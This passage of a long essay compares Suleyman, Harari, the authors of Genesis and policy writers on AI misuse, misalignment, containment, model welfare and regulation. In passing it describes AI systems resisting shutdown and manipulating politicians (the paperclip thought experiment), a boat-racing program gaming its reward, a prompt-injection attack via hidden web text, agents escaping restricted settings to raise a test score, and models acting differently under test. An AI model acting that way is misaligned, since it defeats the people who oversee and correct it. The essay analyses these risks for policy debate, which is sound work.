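| Remedy | Audits, chip controls, licenses and treaties | Institutions that find and correct errors, and a ban on machines posing as people | Engineers align the machines while diplomats align the governments |

The table simplifies the books. Bayesian Investor calls Suleyman mostly "vague about what failure looks like" and finds *Genesis* just as vague, citing its remark that "we might become extinct". The pre-emptive attack in the table comes from one of the more definite passages in Goodreads' *Genesis Quotes*, about a weaker power that believes, "even mistakenly", that its rival is close to total dominance. Harari's column in the table lists AI itself among the sources of danger because he calls it "an alien agent"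 in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.

### Suleyman's forecast and his advice

In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023, the week his book came out, Suleyman distinguished models that are dangerous in themselves from people with bad intentions who use models to do serious harm. He thought bad actors were the problem for the next few years. He saw no evidence yet of a model that could cause mass harm by itself, and he stood by "a decade timeframe" for that danger.

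He said he meant only that the danger was medium-term and wasn't choosing ten years over eight or twelve, which would be 2031 to 2035 counting from the interview. He added that people are very bad at such estimates. At a 2011 conference in Oxford, he recalled, participants passed around a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AI to reach human level, and their answers varied hugely.

Suleyman named two abilities that could bring the date forward. They were autonomy, where a model sets its own goals and chooses its own tools without human oversight, and recursive self-improvement, where a model updates its own code and retrains itself. He said Inflection was working on neither, so he did not think it was dangerous to train a chatbot 100 times larger than the best of the day.

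He also said that national security officials were "much more sober" than people in technology, and that the way to persuade them was to talk about misuse, because they already think in terms of hostile actors. Talk of superintelligence, he said, had put policymakers off. He urged people to "Stop talking about paperclips!" because those who had barely heard of human-level AI knew the story about a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, and they dismissed the whole subject as speculation.

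Suleyman's advice on how to discuss AI risk with officials doesn't depend on his forecast of when misaligned AI might arrive, but he treated the two as one argument for most of the hour. Near the end, Wiblin asked whether misalignment wasn't urgent anyway, given how hard it might be to solve. Suleyman apologized and said he had been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". He called misalignment "a super critical issue" and wanted ten times as many people working on it.

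His advice was probably sound in 2015, but it was already going out of date when he gave it. Two months later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. It mentions intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the same sentence. Kissinger was finishing a book that refers without criticism to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on misaligned AI. Bayesian Investor expects these references, combined with Kissinger's high standing among security officials, to make some political and military leaders take the risks more seriously.

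The advice also has a drawback, because officials who hear only about misuse will probably regulate only that. When Wiblin asked which of the companies' voluntary promises should become law, Suleyman listed three rules: companies should disclose the size of their latest models, models should not help novices make weapons, and they should stay out of elections. Only the disclosure rule has much to do with misalignment, and a model's size reveals little about its aims.

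### Harari on Napoleon and paperclips

A year later Harari presented the paperclip thought experiment to a very large readership. He begins with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues policy by other means, so a victory is worth having only if it serves a political aim. For example, soldiers who come under fire from a religious building could win the skirmish by bombing it but help lose the war, because the bombing turns the public against them.

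Harari, as quoted in *The Alignment Problem* (2026), writes that Napoleon and George W. Bush "fell victim to the alignment problem" because their short-term military goals did not match their countries' long-term interests. Napoleon abolished many of the small German states, which made it easier for the Germans to unite later, and they defeated France in 1871.

In the paperclip example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes apart anything that contains raw material it can use. It also stops people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off, and it manipulates politicians if that helps. It does all this without malice. Harari thinks a social media company makes a smaller version of the same mistake when it tells its software to maximize user engagement.

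Harari also mentions a boat-racing game that shows the problem in a real program. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). A person would have understood that the point was to finish the race, but their program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and keep hitting the same targets. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

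Napoleon is a poor analogy for these machines. He wanted a powerful France and misjudged how to get one, so better advisers might have saved him. The paperclip machine's problem is its goal, not its judgment, and better information would only make it more dangerous. Harari's broad use of "alignment" makes the idea easy to grasp but obscures this difference.

Harari's next argument is stronger. Clausewitz tells generals to serve their country's final goal but doesn't explain how to choose that goal, and Harari argues that the two main philosophical methods for choosing one don't give a machine a safe answer either.

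One method is to follow fixed rules. Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Harari objects that somebody still has to decide whom a rule protects. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, told his judges in 1961 that he had tried to live by Kant's principles. Someone can accept a rule against killing people and still kill those he refuses to count as people. A machine with such a rule would either adopt its makers' view of who counts as a person or form its own.

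The other method is to add up everyone's welfare and choose whatever gives the largest total. Harari objects that nobody has a unit for welfare. Suppose a one-month lockdown of 50 million people would save 10,000 lives with an average of 30 years left to each, or 300,000 years of life in total. If the lockdown makes the month 5 percent worse for everyone, the loss is equivalent to about 208,000 years of life, and the lockdown is worth imposing. If it makes the month 10 percent worse, the loss is about 417,000 years, and it isn't. The answer changes at roughly 7 percent, and no one can measure misery that finely. A government that guesses wrong can lose the next election, but a machine might apply the same guess to every decision it makes.

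Harari concludes that societies have taken their final goals from shared stories, and he fears that computer networks will develop their own. He therefore wants machines that treat their goals as possibly mistaken, and institutions that keep watching them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had worked out a version of the idea that machines should doubt their goals in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since they may know something it doesn't.

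Harari has a good case that no simple formula is safe as a final goal, but he doesn't show that a machine needs one. An assistant can book train tickets without knowing what a good life is, as long as it does what the passenger meant and asks when it isn't sure. AI companies mostly train their models on examples, ratings and written principles, rather than giving the finished model a single quantity to maximize. This works less well as the job gets longer and vaguer. A system that runs part of a company for a month will face many choices its instructions don't cover, and then Harari's question about ultimate goals becomes relevant again.

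### Engineers and diplomats in *Genesis*

Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt divide alignment into two jobs. Engineers have to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. Diplomats have to get governments and companies to agree on how to handle these systems, a task the book calls the "diplomatic alignment of humans", as quoted in Kirkus Reviews.

They are right that neither technical alignment work nor government agreement is enough alone. A laboratory that solves alignment protects nobody from a competitor that skips it. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of aligning their most powerful systems, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time. A treaty that permits only aligned systems won't help if engineers can't tell which systems are aligned.

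The Washington Times reports that the three would prefer that no AI surpassing human intelligence emerge unless it is properly aligned. That would mean stopping at some point if the engineers aren't ready, which is hard to reconcile with the article Kissinger was writing with Allison at the same time, which rejected a pause.

Mundie set out an "architecture of trust" in a talk described in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The architecture combines technical and legal strategies with international adjudication and enforced non-proliferation, and includes geopolitical analysis and policy changes to back the adjudication. By February 2025, according to Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he was calling for a treaty-like agreement on the use of AI.

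Mundie suggested that AI should guide the adjudication. In passages that Losey quotes, *Genesis* similarly argues that only AI can manage some of AI's risks and that several superior AIs could check one another. This is Kissinger's balance of power applied to machines instead of states. But people can trust an AI as judge only if somebody has already aligned it, and alignment is the problem it was supposed to help solve. Several AIs can balance one another only if they go wrong in different ways, and today's leading models may well share the same faults because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

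*Genesis* favors different rules for each country, which creates another problem. Coleman notes the book's warning that authoritarian governments will use AI for repression and export their methods. An AI system perfectly aligned with such a government would carry out the repression reliably, without the leaks and refusals of human staff, so better alignment would make misuse worse for dissidents there.

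### Harms with more than one cause

A rough test is to ask whether the harm would have happened if nobody had wanted it, and whether it would have happened if the AI had worked as its makers intended. Nobody wanted the shop's system to close complaints unread, so that was misalignment. The swindler's voice-cloning software worked as intended, so the swindle was misuse.

Myanmar is harder to classify as either misuse or misalignment. Without the army's propagandists, Facebook's program would have had less hatred to spread, and a program that didn't reward outrage would have shown their posts to fewer people. Either change would probably have helped. It isn't clear that the program was misaligned, because it produced the engagement Facebook wanted. Some of the blame belongs to managers who chose a careless goal and kept it after people warned them. A policy aimed only at malicious users and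 misaligned systems will not address that kind of negligence.

Another mixed case is prompt injection, an attack on AI assistants. A thief hides text in a web page that tells any assistant reading it to forward its owner's emails. The thief is misusing the assistant, but the trick works only because the assistant can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

Suleyman expected misuse first and autonomy later, which assumes that careful companies decide when AI becomes autonomous. But hobbyists were already experimenting with autonomous agents before he gave the interview. In the hardest case for his timetable, an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT in April 2023 and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons on the internet and posted threats on Twitter, and nothing came of it. With a far more capable agent, the same instruction would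 begin as misuse and soon lead to a loss of control.

### What the order changes in policy

People who mainly fear misuse want companies to keep model weights private. The choice is harder for people who mainly fear misalignment, because outside researchers find flaws more easily in a model whose weights they can examine, but nobody can recall a flawed model once its weights are released. Suleyman himself told 80,000 Hours that letting people play with open models had done a lot to make the safety debate more rational.

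Licensing would apply at different times for misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, a regulator can wait until a company is about to release a model, then check what the model can do and who will be allowed to use it. Misalignment can cause trouble earlier, while the company is still training the model or using it internally, so a license that covers only sales would come too late.

Secrecy helps against misuse, because a published account of how to get weapons advice out of a model also serves as instructions for doing it. But a training fault that causes misalignment at one company may also exist at its competitors, who need to hear about it quickly. Suleyman proposed a decent compromise for both dangers, in which companies would tell one another about weaknesses in confidence for about 60 days before the public learns of them.

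A pause on training new models would do little to stop criminals from using the existing ones, though it would delay their access to better tools. It makes more sense against misalignment, where the worst danger comes from systems that nobody has trained yet, but it helps only if all the leading developers stop and researchers use the time well. Suleyman saw no point in stopping alone, because he thought others would build the same models anyway.

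Governments that can't decide whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger could start with measures that help against both, such as outside audits and protecting model weights from theft. Thieves could use a stolen model for crime, and its developer could no longer correct the stolen copy's faults or shut it down.

### The ten-year estimate after three years

Suleyman's forecast was about models that could cause mass harm on their own. No model has done that, and smaller faults would not refute the forecast. For example, an AI agent might work around a website's restriction instead of stopping. If its developer didn't want this and no customer asked for it, rules against misuse would not prevent it, so it would count as mild misalignment.

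But Suleyman was wrong about autonomous agents, a closely related matter. When Wiblin asked what would keep useful ones from appearing for another ten years, Suleyman answered that he didn't think there would be useful examples. Within about three years, agents were finishing long software jobs on their own. His two reasons for moving the date forward were autonomy and AI that improves itself, and AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. By his own criteria, people should expect the danger sooner than he did in 2023. He now seems to agree about the urgency, since Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls containment and alignment "the urgent challenge facing humanity in the 21st century".

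Suleyman also told Wiblin that alignment gets easier as models grow. He recalled people saying that GPT-3 would always be racist and toxic, whereas larger models turned out to be much easier to constrain. He was right about racist and toxic output, but getting around restrictions is a different problem, and a more capable model can be better at it.

### The case for putting misuse first in 2023

Suleyman's order of priorities was still reasonable when he chose it. In September 2023, most people used AI through chatbots that did nothing until someone typed a question, and scammers were already using cloned voices. Researchers could test whether a chatbot would explain how to make a poison, but could learn only a limited amount about capable autonomous systems that did not exist yet. A legislator could also vote for a rule against weapons advice without taking a side on superintelligence. That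 same month, the Carnegie Endowment called claims of imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed" and warned that leaders who acted on them might divert resources from more certain problems, adopt risky policies and shut important voices out of the debate.

Later events support much of this. Criminals learned to use AI for cyberattacks, and the testers and security staff that companies needed to guard against misuse can also look for misalignment.

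But this argument supports spending more on misuse in 2023, and it doesn't justify leaving misalignment until later. Work on a problem has to start early enough to finish before the problem arrives. If serious misuse was due in 2025 and defenses would take two years, while dangerous misalignment was due in 2033 and would take ten years to solve, work on both had to begin in 2023. Wiblin made the same point without the numbers, and Suleyman agreed. If dangerous misalignment arrives in 2028 instead, work on it should have started in 2018.

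## Containing a technology and containing a machine

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman mostly uses "containment" to mean keeping control of a technology as it spreads. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which he wrote for Microsoft AI in November 2025, he uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" a system that keeps getting smarter than the people running it.

The book uses "containment" to mean containment of a technology. The newer sense, containment of a system, means limiting what one AI system can do, whatever its goals. With AI models that design molecules, for example, a government contains the technology by keeping such models away from people who would make poisons, while a laboratory contains its own system by letting it suggest molecules but not order ingredients or run the equipment.

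Either kind of containment can succeed without the other. For example, a model may be on a million laptops but only able to answer questions, or it may exist in only one building but be free to spend its owner's money.

Containing a system also differs from aligning it, which means working on its aims. Suleyman wants an AI "that won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box", which would require alignment so that it won't and containment so that it can't.

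### The 2023 argument with Harari

Suleyman and Harari were already using the word "containment" differently in *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), a conversation The Economist filmed in London six days after *The Coming Wave* came out. The magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who sat on its board with Suleyman, asked him to describe the year 2028.

He expected AI that could plan and act, and he proposed testing it by giving an AI $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, get it made and sell it. According to VoiceTube's transcript, he thought an AI would quite likely do most of this by itself within five years. Harari replied that this would be the end of human-dominated history, though not necessarily of humanity.

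Harari compared AI to a fleet of alien spaceships due to arrive in five years, whose crews might cure cancer or take over the planet. Suleyman said the comparison was unhelpful because aliens have agency by default, whereas AI systems would be "tools that we can apply in narrow settings". Harari answered that the tools would have at least the potential for agency, and asked how anyone could stop something more intelligent than themselves from developing it.

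Harari used "containing AI" to mean controlling intelligent machines. Suleyman mostly meant controlling a wave of technology, and he had already given up on stopping its spread, which he called its destiny over the next two to four decades. But he also wanted to limit the machines themselves by taking some abilities, including autonomy and self-improvement, "off the table" for the time being, and by requiring licenses and audits of any company that experimented with them. These limits fit badly with his forecast for 2028, because an AI that runs most of a business for three months is autonomous by any ordinary standard.

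### What carries over from the book

In one respect, containing an AI system looks easier than containing a technology. A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides what the model can connect to, whereas nobody could decide where every car went after Ford had sold it. Suleyman's history of technologies that spread therefore doesn't show that a company can't limit its own AI system.

Containing a machine also avoids much of the surveillance that Suleyman feared in 2023. A government may have to watch its citizens to contain a technology, but a company that wants to contain a machine mainly has to watch the machine. The machine has no privacy to lose unless it turns out to be conscious, a possibility that Suleyman rejects. Users do lose some privacy if the company reads what they type.

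Rapid progress is as much of a problem as before, since limits that work on one model may not work on the next. AI's wide usefulness also remains a problem, because each limit may remove something customers want.

Competition is almost the same problem for containing a machine as for containing a technology. Suleyman writes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that developers of less safe systems might progress faster and operate more freely. One company can limit one system by good engineering, but getting all the others to do the same takes laws, treaties and a way to check compliance, which is the problem he started with in 2023.

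### Humanist Superintelligence

Suleyman proposes building a different kind of superintelligence, which he calls Humanist Superintelligence. It would far exceed people at particular jobs but have limited autonomy and remain subordinate to humans. He argues that a series of systems for separate domains "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system designed to outperform everyone at everything.

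His best example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20 percent, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books. A system like this has to read test results, request more and name a disease. It doesn't need to hold money or write software, so a hospital loses nothing by leaving out the connections that would let it do so.

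But MAI-DxO does its narrow job by directing general-purpose language models, which can also write computer code and discuss chemistry. The hospital has contained such a model only by choosing what to connect it to, and somebody can add a connection next week. A model trained only on chest scans would be much safer in this respect, because it would have no other abilities to misuse. It would also be less useful, and probably worse at cases that need wide knowledge.

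Another of Suleyman's examples doesn't fit the proposal. He promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, get things done and feel supported, and few jobs seem less specialized. By December 2026 he was predicting that AI models would be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026). Suleyman said this made safety, alignment and containment the only thing that matters. He also said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the leading models, but he gave cost as the reason, and such a short delay would do little to contain AI.

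### Whether containment should come first

In January 2026 Suleyman said that containment must come before alignment. There is a good case for this order, because a model's limits are easier to check than its aims. Researchers can't yet look inside a model and confirm what it aims at, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. But if a system has no access to a bank account, its owner knows that it can't make a transfer, whatever its aims.

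Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and its limits have a 10 percent chance of failing if it is. The chance of disaster is then 1 percent, compared with 10 percent without the limits. But a more capable system might get past the same limits 80 percent of the time, which would raise the chance of disaster to 8 percent, only slightly lower than with no limits.

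The main objection to relying on containment is that engineers design limits against the failures they can imagine, and a more capable system may find others. Suleyman doesn't deny this. He wrote in 2025 that nobody he had met, in companies or in safety research, had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that such a system is safe. In 2026 he described an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, none of them superintelligent, got out of the restricted settings meant to hold them. Containment is a sensible first safeguard for current systems, but it is least dependable for the superintelligence he has in mind.

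Limits also get in the way of useful work. Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents and each takes 500 actions a day. A person who approves one action every 30 seconds gets through 960 in eight hours, so the company would need about 104 people to check all 100,000. Checking only the riskiest 1 percent would take about one person, but something has to pick out those actions, and at that speed it would probably be another AI system. The company would need to know that this second system was reliable, so some alignment would be necessary before containment could work.

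Even a system that only gives advice can do harm, because people act on advice. In 2023 Harari imagined an AI that invents financial products too complicated for anyone to understand, earns billions with them and then brings down the world economy. This could happen even if every limit on the AI held. Bankers would sell the products because they were profitable, as they did before the 2008 crash with products that few of them understood.

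Suleyman's reply is to build narrower systems with less autonomy and forgo some benefits. He told Harari that "some fruit may just not be picked for a while", and that people might look back and think they could have gone faster. This position is consistent, and it would reduce the danger from the companies that adopted it. But they would find it hard to hold back while a competitor took the benefits they had given up.

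### The dispute over model welfare

A limit that works whatever a system's goals are should also work whatever the system has learned to say about itself. Suleyman seems to doubt that limits are this strong, because he has spent more than a year arguing against AI that seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that companies should build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI". In June 2026 he called Anthropic's speculation about consciousness in its model Claude "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026).

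Suleyman (2026) gave the full argument that September in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He objects to Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic uses in training that describes the values and behavior it wants from Claude. Anthropic writes there that it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is open enough to call for caution. Anthropic calls work on what people might owe to such a system "model welfare".

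Suleyman calls it circular to take Claude's expressed uncertainty about its moral status as a sign that it may be conscious, because Anthropic trains Claude to be uncertain. He also objects to Anthropic encouraging human-like qualities in Claude, including curiosity about its own existence. He thinks consciousness is very likely biological, since it probably evolved to help living bodies stay alive, and a language model has no body to maintain.

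He considers all this a control problem because a system that has learned that it may be conscious may also act as if it had rights. It could then see its restrictions as unjust imprisonment, which would give it a reason to resist them beyond any that came from its task. He writes that controlling such a system "may well be impossible".

The 2026 incident only partly supports Suleyman. He asks readers to imagine those agents believing that people were violating their rights, but they escaped while pursuing a higher test score. Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't need a sense of injustice to resist being switched off either. If companies stopped training models to wonder about their consciousness, they would remove one possible motive for resistance but leave the more ordinary ones. Suleyman could answer that an extra motive is still worth avoiding, and that a machine with a moral complaint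 would win human allies more easily than one trying to make paperclips. Researchers could test part of this by training two otherwise identical models, one to be unsure whether it is conscious and one to deny that it is, and seeing which accepts correction more readily.

*The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate the chance that Claude is a moral patient nor to "dismiss it out of hand". The company also agrees with part of the circularity objection, writing in the constitution that it does not treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence, because training shapes them. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, whatever Claude's moral status. This directly answers Suleyman's worry, but it depends on the training working, so it is a form of alignment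 and has the same weaknesses.

Anthropic has made fairly small concessions to its models. It lets some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users in rare, extreme cases. When it retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and then set up a blog for it. Neither measure lets a model prevent its own retirement. Suleyman is more worried about where such measures lead.

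Robert Long, a philosopher who directs the AI welfare organization Eleos, thinks people should take models' answers about their feelings "with a grain of salt", according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*. He still thinks it is worth asking, because the answers may come to mean more as models improve and because asking sets a good precedent in case AI ever becomes conscious.

Another objection comes from a writer more worried about human welfare. *Mustafa Suleyman's Seemingly Conscious AI post* says that an AI making a serious, sustained argument for its own consciousness would be a "5-alarm fire" for safety. Training models never to make such claims would remove that warning. This is a strong point against Suleyman, since a model that has learned to deny being conscious gives no better evidence about whether it is conscious than one that has learned to be unsure.

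Suleyman is also more certain than his argument allows. He opens the September essay by stating that AIs are not conscious, but later admits that the science of consciousness is unsettled. On stage in December, as Lichtenberg reported, he said that a being is conscious if it can suffer, and that only something with a biological pain network can suffer. That definition excludes machines before anyone has examined one. When the interviewer mentioned research that found patterns inside models that work somewhat like pain, Suleyman replied that they had no manifestation in biology.

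People could mistakenly treat a tool as a person and make it harder to control, or they could create millions of beings that suffer and train them not to mention it. Suleyman worries mainly about the first mistake. Companies could reduce both risks by studying whether models have interests without encouraging the models they sell to dwell on the question. Those models would still encounter the idea that they might have interests, because they also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about imprisoned robots.

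### Harari and Suleyman in 2026

Harari and Suleyman spoke again in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), which Microsoft published on 18 November. In 2023 a journalist had asked them about jobs, democracy and whether rival countries could agree on limits. This time they discussed whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand. Harari had made a similar point at the end of the 2023 conversation, saying that humanity would probably be all right if it spent as much on developing its own minds as on AI, but that he didn't see this happening.

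Suleyman's language has moved closer to Harari's since their first conversation. He once rejected the comparison with aliens, but now warns that companies may create a "synthetic species" (a "silicon species" in the headline of Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026)). He still insists that there is nobody inside the machine. In 2023 he treated agency as something developers could simply leave out, but he now fears that they will train it into the machine.

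Harari told *The Economist* in August 2026 that on current trends AI would quite probably surpass people and take control within ten years, but that this was not inevitable. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) also reports his complaint that company leaders often call the loss of control inevitable, which relieves them of responsibility. Suleyman had used the word "inevitable" in 2023, when Minton Beddoes asked why he kept building AI, but he meant the technology's arrival, not the loss of control.

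In 2023 Harari proposed new institutions outside the companies, with enough money, expertise and public trust to react quickly. Suleyman said he would give a trusted, impartial panel of experts access to everything at Inflection. Such access matters more for containing a system than for containing a technology, because outsiders cannot otherwise see the limits on a company's own model.

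## Former officials and policy advisers on the power of AI companies

Suleyman said he would open everything at Inflection to a panel of experts, but nobody could have forced him to do it or stopped him from changing his mind. Several former officials see this lack of outside control as the main danger of AI. Wheeler, Schaake, Harding and, with reservations, Clegg argue that a few companies make decisions for everybody, and that the people affected can't overrule them or vote them out.

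### Power without accountability

In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his Starlink satellite network near Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused. The satellites were working properly, and he may have been right to refuse. But governments normally decide whether to support a military attack, and voters could not hold Musk to account for his decision.

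This fear differs from fear of the technology itself. A model that might escape its developer's control would be just as dangerous in a government laboratory. Making a model safer wouldn't stop one company from deciding who may use it and on what terms, but a court or regulator with the power to overrule the company could.

Wheeler does not oppose AI, and he thinks trying to slow it is as futile as trying to stop the sunrise. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, write that the "more immediate and tangible risk" is that a handful of people make the decisions about AI and answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. Brookings Press is due to publish their book on the subject, *Power & Peril*.

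Universities did much of the early work behind systems like ChatGPT, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant new models, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on Harding's book and two others. That alone doesn't give them public power, since companies also build nearly all cars. Wheeler and Baer need to show that others depend on these firms and can't go elsewhere. They point out that a few companies own the models, the cloud computing and much of the software in between, so a start-up with a medical app could lose its business if one of them changed its terms. Open-weights models weaken this argument a little, because the start-up could switch to one that is only some months behind the leading models.

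In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake (2024) is more concerned about companies that take over the work of the state, such as facial recognition firms that track people for the police. Citizens may find it hard to learn what such companies do. In a similar case in 2021, The Dalles, a small Oregon city, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. The city released the figures a year later, and they showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of its water.

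Schaake wants companies that do a government's work to be as open as the government would have to be. Officials could write much of this into contracts. For example, a police department could refuse to buy face recognition from a firm that won't publish its error rate. But the rule would not apply to a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

### A new agency for digital companies

Wheeler takes his model from America's Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century, when a few industrialists dominated railroads, oil and steel. *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today* compares the banker J. P. Morgan, who said that men who own property "can do what they want with it", with Mark Zuckerberg, whose motto was "Move fast and break things". Wheeler thinks both meant that they would make the rules. Congress eventually passed antitrust and food safety laws and created agencies to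 regulate big companies.

Congress set up a commission to regulate the railroads in 1887, but the Supreme Court ruled ten years later that the commission had no power to set their prices, and Congress granted that power only in 1906. If a regulator of AI companies also took 19 years to become effective, it would be far too late.

Wheeler wants a new federal agency, with well-paid experts, to oversee digital companies. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* describes how it would work:

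1. The agency identifies a risk and estimates how serious it is.
2. It brings experts from the industry together with its own to write a code of conduct.
3. It decides whether the code is good enough.
4. It checks whether companies follow the code and penalizes those that don't.

With voice cloning, for instance, the agency might reject a draft that lets users tick a box to confirm they have the speaker's consent, then accept one that requires the speaker to read out a random sentence first. Wheeler prefers this to writing detailed rules into law because lawmakers tend to imagine the future in terms of what they already know. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures.

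An agency's rules can be fragile, as Wheeler's own time in office shows. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), under Wheeler, barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It repealed the rules under his successor in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that existing law did not allow them. A new law would deal with the court's objection, as Wheeler says, but the agency could still reverse itself every time the presidency changed hands.

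Senator Michael Bennet, who endorsed Wheeler's book, introduced a bill for such an agency in 2022, but Congress has not passed it. Supporters have not settled the basic design either. In March 2026, the New Digital Regulator Summit's *Research Agenda* still listed as open questions which industries the agency should cover and how it should share work with existing regulators.

### How Britain got its 14-day rule

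Harding looks for cases where democracies handled a new technology well and finds the closest parallel to AI in the arguments over in vitro fertilization (IVF). After Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in 1978, people worried about the influence of companies and about what it means to be human. They also argued over whether scientists should experiment on embryos left over from treatment.

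Evidence could not settle the argument. People who believed that a human life begins at fertilization regarded the experiments as killing, while others thought that a cluster of cells too small to see was not yet a human life. In 1982 the British government gave the question to a committee of sixteen that included doctors, lawyers and social workers and was chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock.

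The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo, which was easier than deciding when a person begins to exist. Biologists explained that a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about 15 days and marks where the body will form. Before then the embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it an individual, and it has no nerves to feel pain. The committee recommended banning anyone from keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and creating an authority to license any research before that.

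The committee's members never fully agreed. Three opposed all research on embryos, another four opposed creating embryos for research, and the committee printed their objections with its report in 1984. The next year, a bill to ban almost all embryo research won a large majority in the House of Commons before it ran out of time. Scientists then spent years explaining their work to politicians, and in 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research up to the limit. Anyone who breaks the limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

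Scientists, inspectors and judges can all count 14 days and get the same answer, so people who disagreed about the embryo's moral status could still agree on whether someone had broken the law. The committee could have defended day 12 or 13 almost as well, since nothing morally important happens at midnight on day 14.

Harding calls this rule the century's most innovative and world-leading scientific regulation, which the reviewer in *Silicon Sovereigns* reasonably thinks is an overstatement. The rule was also easy to follow for its first 26 years, because until 2016 laboratories could rarely keep embryos alive for much more than a week. Once they could do so, pressure to change the rule grew, and in November 2024 the British regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

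### Where AI differs from an embryo

A legislature can set an exact number for AI too. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. An inspector can check this almost as easily as a date. But while a 14-day embryo is the same today as it was in 1990, a given amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. Models as capable as those the threshold now covers will therefore soon fall below it, as they would under the November chip rule.

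Researchers have also not found a visible change that marks the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous, as the primitive streak marks a stage in an embryo's development, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The reviewer adds that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, helping people to have a child, so it was easier to say what lay outside it, whereas AI companies want to do nearly everything.

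Britain could also decide the embryo question alone, because a foreign laboratory that kept embryos for 20 days might offend British voters but could not hurt them. A dangerous AI system in another country could hurt them. Stopping at day 14 also meant giving up an experiment, whereas limiting AI could mean giving up a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A limit on conduct would last longer than one on computing. For example, lawmakers could ban companies from running any AI system that copies itself onto computers its owner doesn't control. Investigators could determine whether a system had done this, and the rule would mean the same thing in ten years. But investigators might learn of a violation only after the system had escaped.

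A committee like Warnock's would probably be more useful for settling moral disputes about AI than for dealing with AI's most dangerous abilities. People disagree about how old a child should be to have an AI companion, and about whether an employer may let software dismiss someone. On such questions, as with embryo research, having a clear limit may matter more than exactly where it is.

### Treaties and the fear of losing to rivals

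Harding's other main example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon. Next Big Idea Club's *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* summarizes her argument that compromise was possible even when nuclear war was a real threat. The Morning Star reviewer replies that only two powers could reach space in the 1960s, both relatively stable, and that the world is more chaotic now. The two powers also gave up fairly little, because the treaty doesn't ban missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

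A less famous part of the treaty may suit AI better. It makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those companies. A similar clause in an AI treaty would stop governments from treating the harm their companies do abroad as a private matter. Rival governments could accept the clause without agreeing on how powerful an AI system may be.

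Clegg wants a treaty to protect the open internet and an alliance of "techno-democracies", including the United States, the European Union and India. According to New Digital Age, he wants the members to set common standards and share AI technology, so that each country does not have to build its own. He differs most from the others because he worries at least as much about governments dividing the internet as about companies running it. In *Nick Clegg's Meta morality*, the philosopher Stock (2025) complains that he blames online hostility on causes such as the 2008 financial crash and the pandemic, but not on Facebook.

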